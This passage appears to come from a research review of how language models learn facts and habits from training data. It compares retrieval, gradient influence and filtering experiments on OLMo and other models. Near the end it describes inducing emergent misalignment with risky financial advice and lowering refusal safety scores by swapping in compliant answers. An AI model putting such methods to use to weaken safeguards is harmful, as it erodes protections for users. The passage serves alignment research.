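4. They restored the previous checkpoint, including the state of the optimizer, and trained on the altered batch.

For simple facts such as "the capital city of France is Paris", the researchers chose which documents to replace in two ways. They first replaced documents that mentioned both Paris and France, which affected between 0.5% and 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy fell but stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so general damage to the model does not explain the results.

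Documents that mention both names therefore help a model learn a fact but account for only part of what it learns from a batch. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that models kept many facts after training without sentences that mention both names. It is less clear which of the other documents matter, because the broader match covered 17% to 44% of the batch.

Nadkarni and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, many of which have no obvious names to match. They used each question and its correct answer as a search query for BM25 and for DPR, an encoder trained for question answering, and replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents per question. The table shows the percentage of the chosen questions that the model then answered correctly, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

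| Model | Questions | Original data | Without BM25's documents | Without DPR's documents | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | MMLU (many subjects) | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| | OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| | SciQ (science) | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| | OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
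| | SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

If the model had learned the answers entirely from the replaced documents, accuracy would have fallen to the level in the last column. Replacing the documents retrieved by BM25 caused between 22% and 66% of that drop, and replacing those retrieved by DPR caused between 6% and 48%.

The third column also shows how noisy training is. The researchers chose these questions because the model had answered them correctly, yet it got only 78% to 90% right when they repeated the training with nothing changed. They attribute this to small differences in how the computation runs across many processors. Without these repeated runs, they could easily have blamed the missing documents for the whole fall from 100%.

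In the reverse experiment, they moved matching documents from the next batch into the current one to see whether the model would learn the answers sooner. With the documents BM25 retrieved, the larger model's accuracy on SciQ rose from 11.9% to 59.4%, and with DPR's it rose to 49.6%. BM25's documents had the larger effect on every set of questions, with both models and in both directions. But DPR dates from 2020, so a newer encoder might do better.

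Some of the remaining accuracy may come from documents that the searches missed. GPT-5 judged the top 20 documents for each question or fact, and found that between 10% and 61% of them, depending on the dataset and the search method, contained enough information to give the answer. Searching further down the list is unlikely to help, since replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference in early tests. Nadkarni and colleagues also left all earlier batches unchanged, so the model may already have partly learned the answers from those. They did not use influence scores, so their results apply only to the search stage of the pipeline.

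### Comparing search and gradients by their effect

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared text search with gradient methods by measuring how much each method's choices changed a model. Their own method, DABGO, reverses the usual calculation. Instead of estimating how training on an example would affect the output, it trains the finished model on the output and checks which training examples are affected. It makes two copies of the model, trains one for ten steps to make the output more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, and compares the loss of each training example under the two copies:

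score(z, q) = |L(z; θ_more) − L(z; θ_less)|

The calculation needs no gradients for individual training examples, but it takes two passes over the whole corpus.

They trained one small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and another on 2 million tokens of old books, then traced sentences the models had written. In their version of the tail-patch test, they trained the model for one step on a method's top k examples together. The table gives the resulting change in the probability of the traced sentence, as a percentage of its original value.

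| Method | Wikipedia, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | Books, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 95.0 | 104.4 |
| Gecko (text encoder) | 43.5 | 55.2 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 177.7 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 258.6 | 470.7 |

BM25 was nearly as good as DABGO for Wikipedia and better with a single example. For the books, which differ in style as well as subject, the encoder was much better than BM25. This supports choosing the search method to suit the behaviour.

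TrackStar's poor result is surprising because its passages had a much larger effect than BM25's in Chang and colleagues' own tail-patch test on a large model. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar's curvature matrix that comes from the queries. They also counted any change in probability, even a fall, as a success.

The test also favours DABGO. A small training step on example z changes the loss on output q by about as much as the same step on q changes the loss on z, so the test measures nearly the same quantity as DABGO's score. TrackStar estimates a different quantity because it applies a curvature correction and unit normalisation.

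In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of influence, using an image classifier simple enough to calculate them almost exactly. The ranking of examples by the effect of one training step had almost no correlation with the ranking by the inverse-Hessian formula. Rankings based on removing an example also differed from those based on giving it extra weight. An accurate method can therefore fail a test because it estimates a different kind of influence from the one the test measures.

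Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the book model without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples. The loss on the traced sentences was consistently highest when the examples DABGO ranked highest were removed. Retraining avoids a test that resembles the method, but the experiment covered only four sentences and did not compare the results with removing random examples.

### Influence maps checked by unlearning

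Influence scores for single documents may be too noisy to interpret even when averages over many documents are informative. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore traced abilities to groups of documents in the OLMo 3 pretraining data. Their project, Capabilibara, sorts documents into 576 bins by combining 24 topics with 24 formats. They sampled about 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in all, and used TrackStar to calculate each bin's average influence on four multiple-choice tests. This took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

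The influence map for SocialIQA, a test about people's feelings and intentions, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with each of the maps for social-science knowledge, scientific knowledge and scientific reasoning. The correlations among those three were much higher, at 0.76 to 0.86. The most influential bin for SocialIQA combined literature with customer support. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the influential categories more broadly as narrative and interpersonal writing, including question-and-answer threads.

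To check the maps, Matlin and colleagues had the model unlearn text with high influence on a test and, separately, random text on the same topic. Random text on the same topic is a stricter control than random text from the whole corpus, because any text about literature might affect the SocialIQA score. They made 72 of these comparisons for each test.

| Test | Extra fall in accuracy from unlearning influential text (percentage points) |
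|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| Scientific knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 |
| Scientific reasoning | −0.26 |

The effect for SocialIQA was small but clear. The two knowledge tests showed little or no effect, and for scientific reasoning the random text mattered slightly more. Matlin and colleagues call these results "partial causal validation". They also report that unlearning had selective effects in two other open models, although the maps differed.

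A positive result means less here than it would after retraining. TrackStar selects documents whose gradients resemble the test's, so unlearning them should worsen performance on the test almost by design. The three weaker results suggest that even this effect is not guaranteed.

The maps also show average influence per document, not each bin's total contribution. The largest bin in the corpus has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, but the sample gives them about equal weight. A rare kind of writing could therefore have the highest average influence and still contribute very little overall.

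### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an attempt to remove habits from a model by removing fine-tuning examples. They started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after mid-training and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the dataset behind the published model. They studied seven behaviours:

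- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee ranked all 25,000 examples for each behaviour using several methods, including EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a language model judge that read every example. They removed the top 10% or 25%, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Another language model scored the answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

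Refusal was the only behaviour that clearly changed when the examples chosen for it were removed. For most of the others, removing the chosen examples had no more effect than removing random ones. The model told users that their feelings were valid no less often after 2,500 examples chosen for this behaviour were removed, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples, or about 50, contained "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Deleting the bold markers from training examples did not reduce the model's use of bold text either.

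Measuring unrelated behaviours too can help expose a false success. In one test, removing the training data selected with a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks. However, the resulting model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour, because the fine-tuning had worked badly.

### The positive control

A null result could mean that the ranking methods don't work at all, so Rosser and Lee tested them on a behaviour with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to select half of the mixture for removal.

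| What was removed | Share of the financial examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random examples | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC's choices | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method's choices | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe's choices | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge's choices | 97.3% | 0% |
| All the financial examples | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. EK-FAC did only 1.8 points better than random removal, and with about 800 answers per model, that difference could easily be chance. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the financial examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so counting correctly labelled examples is a poor substitute for retraining.

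This control is much easier than the main task. The harmful examples made up half of the data and came from a single source, so a model could recognise them by their subject. The control doesn't show whether the methods could find 50 scattered examples among 25,000.

### Taught or already there

Fine-tuning on coding problems alone gave the most informative result. The model still presented both sides of an issue and leaned liberal, although nothing in a coding problem obviously teaches either behaviour. Bold text and validating feelings appeared less strongly, and refusal did not increase. When Rosser and Lee added to the coding data the examples that the judge and the probe had linked to refusal, refusal returned. Refusal is therefore the only behaviour for which they have evidence both from removing the examples and from adding them.

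They offer two explanations for the other behaviours. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread across nearly all the examples, or the model may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. They think the second is more likely, because OLMo 3's mid-training data already included instruction-following examples and reasoning traces.

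Two further checks support this. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay" made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and in some cases its behaviour fully matched. Rosser and Lee also cut off the published model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It showed most of the behaviours, but validating feelings and refusing seemed to first appear in fine-tuning.

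When part of the study was repeated on a version of OLMo 3 without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. But models that scored lower on a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, so part of the improvement may have come from off-topic answers.

One reader pointed out that mid-training and fine-tuning now use such similar data that the boundary between them is blurred, which is why the experiment without mid-training matters. Another suggested that no filter could remove the features that bring out an assistant character, because they are spread through the text in ways nobody can interpret. The bold-text result is uncertain. In a quick replication, a third reader found that removing bold markers did help if it covered more than the coding examples. The same reader also found much more bold text in the mid-trained model's output than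 the original study had, perhaps because the questions differed.

The study also used a small adapter and very little data. Its fine-tuned model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published one. Much of what fine-tuning changed may have been the model's ability to stay on task. A full run with 100 times as many examples could teach the model habits that this small run only brought out, and filtering might work better on newly taught habits. The judge's instructions may also have been a weakness, because they were to ignore an example's topic and look for signs such as deference and hedging, which makes little sense for finding the source of bold text.

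### Changing the same examples in different ways

Removal may also be too weak a test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared removal with other changes to the same training examples. It studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four models, the researchers used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention. They took 1,600 from the top, which should strengthen abstention, and 1,600 from the bottom, which should weaken it. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or replaced its answers with either abstentions or compliant answers.

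Deleting the examples or doubling their weight was no more reliable than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes had the opposite of the predicted effect. Replacing the examples' answers worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after training on abstaining answers.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top of the ranking rewritten | Bottom of the ranking rewritten |
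|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though the deletion results had suggested otherwise. On OLMo 2 1B, rewriting the examples chosen by EK-FAC also had a larger lasting effect than rewriting those chosen by TRAK, plain gradients or a probe. The probe tended to pick examples whose responses already abstained, so there was little to rewrite.

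This is weaker evidence about where the original behaviour came from. Rewriting answers adds new content to the training data, so a strong effect shows that the new answers to those prompts matter, without showing that the old answers did. Many of the selected prompts were about things nobody can know. A text search for such prompts might have found equally good places to intervene, but the comparison did not include one.

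In a test on refusing harmful requests, changing the training answers lowered safety scores even when the examples were chosen at random. On one set of harmful prompts, OLMo 2 7B's safety score was 79.2% after ordinary training. It fell to 33.4% when the researchers replaced the answers with compliant ones in examples expected to strengthen refusal, and to 34.6% when they did the same with random examples. The choice of examples mattered more on another set of prompts, where the score fell from 84.1% to 41.6% with the selected examples and to 63.1% with random ones.

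### Explaining a null result

When removing the top-ranked examples doesn't change the behaviour, a useful first step is to repeat the original training to see how much the behaviour varies by chance. If the removal had no effect beyond this variation, there are four main explanations, each needing a different control.

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor candidates: the search missed the examples responsible | Score a random sample from outside the candidate set, or the whole dataset if possible | Many examples outside the set score as high as those in it, and removing them weakens the behaviour |
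| Poor scores: the influence method ranked the wrong examples | Plant a similar behaviour, equally rare, then remove its examples by label and by score | Removal by label works but removal by score does not |
| Redundant data: the remaining examples teach the same thing | Remove larger and larger groups, and train on separate parts of the data | The behaviour survives until nearly all the relevant examples are gone, and several parts can each produce it alone |
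| Already present: the model learned the behaviour at an earlier stage | Test the model from before this stage, then train it on unrelated data | The behaviour is already there, or appears after unrelated training |

Poor candidates cannot explain the result in Rosser and Lee's study, because every method scored all 25,000 examples. Their positive control makes poor scores a less likely explanation for the judge and the probe, but not for EK-FAC. A rare planted behaviour would have been a fairer test of all three methods.

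Redundant data and an earlier origin are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Coding problems could produce a liberal lean because they teach it weakly or because they bring out something the model had already learned. Repeating the coding-only training on a model without mid-training helps to separate the two, since the lean should be just as strong there if the coding problems teach it. Rosser and Lee found that the gap between narrow and full fine-tuning was larger without mid-training, which suggests that mid-training supplied at least part of the behaviour. To trace the behaviour further, an investigator would have to alter the mid-training data and repeat both stages.
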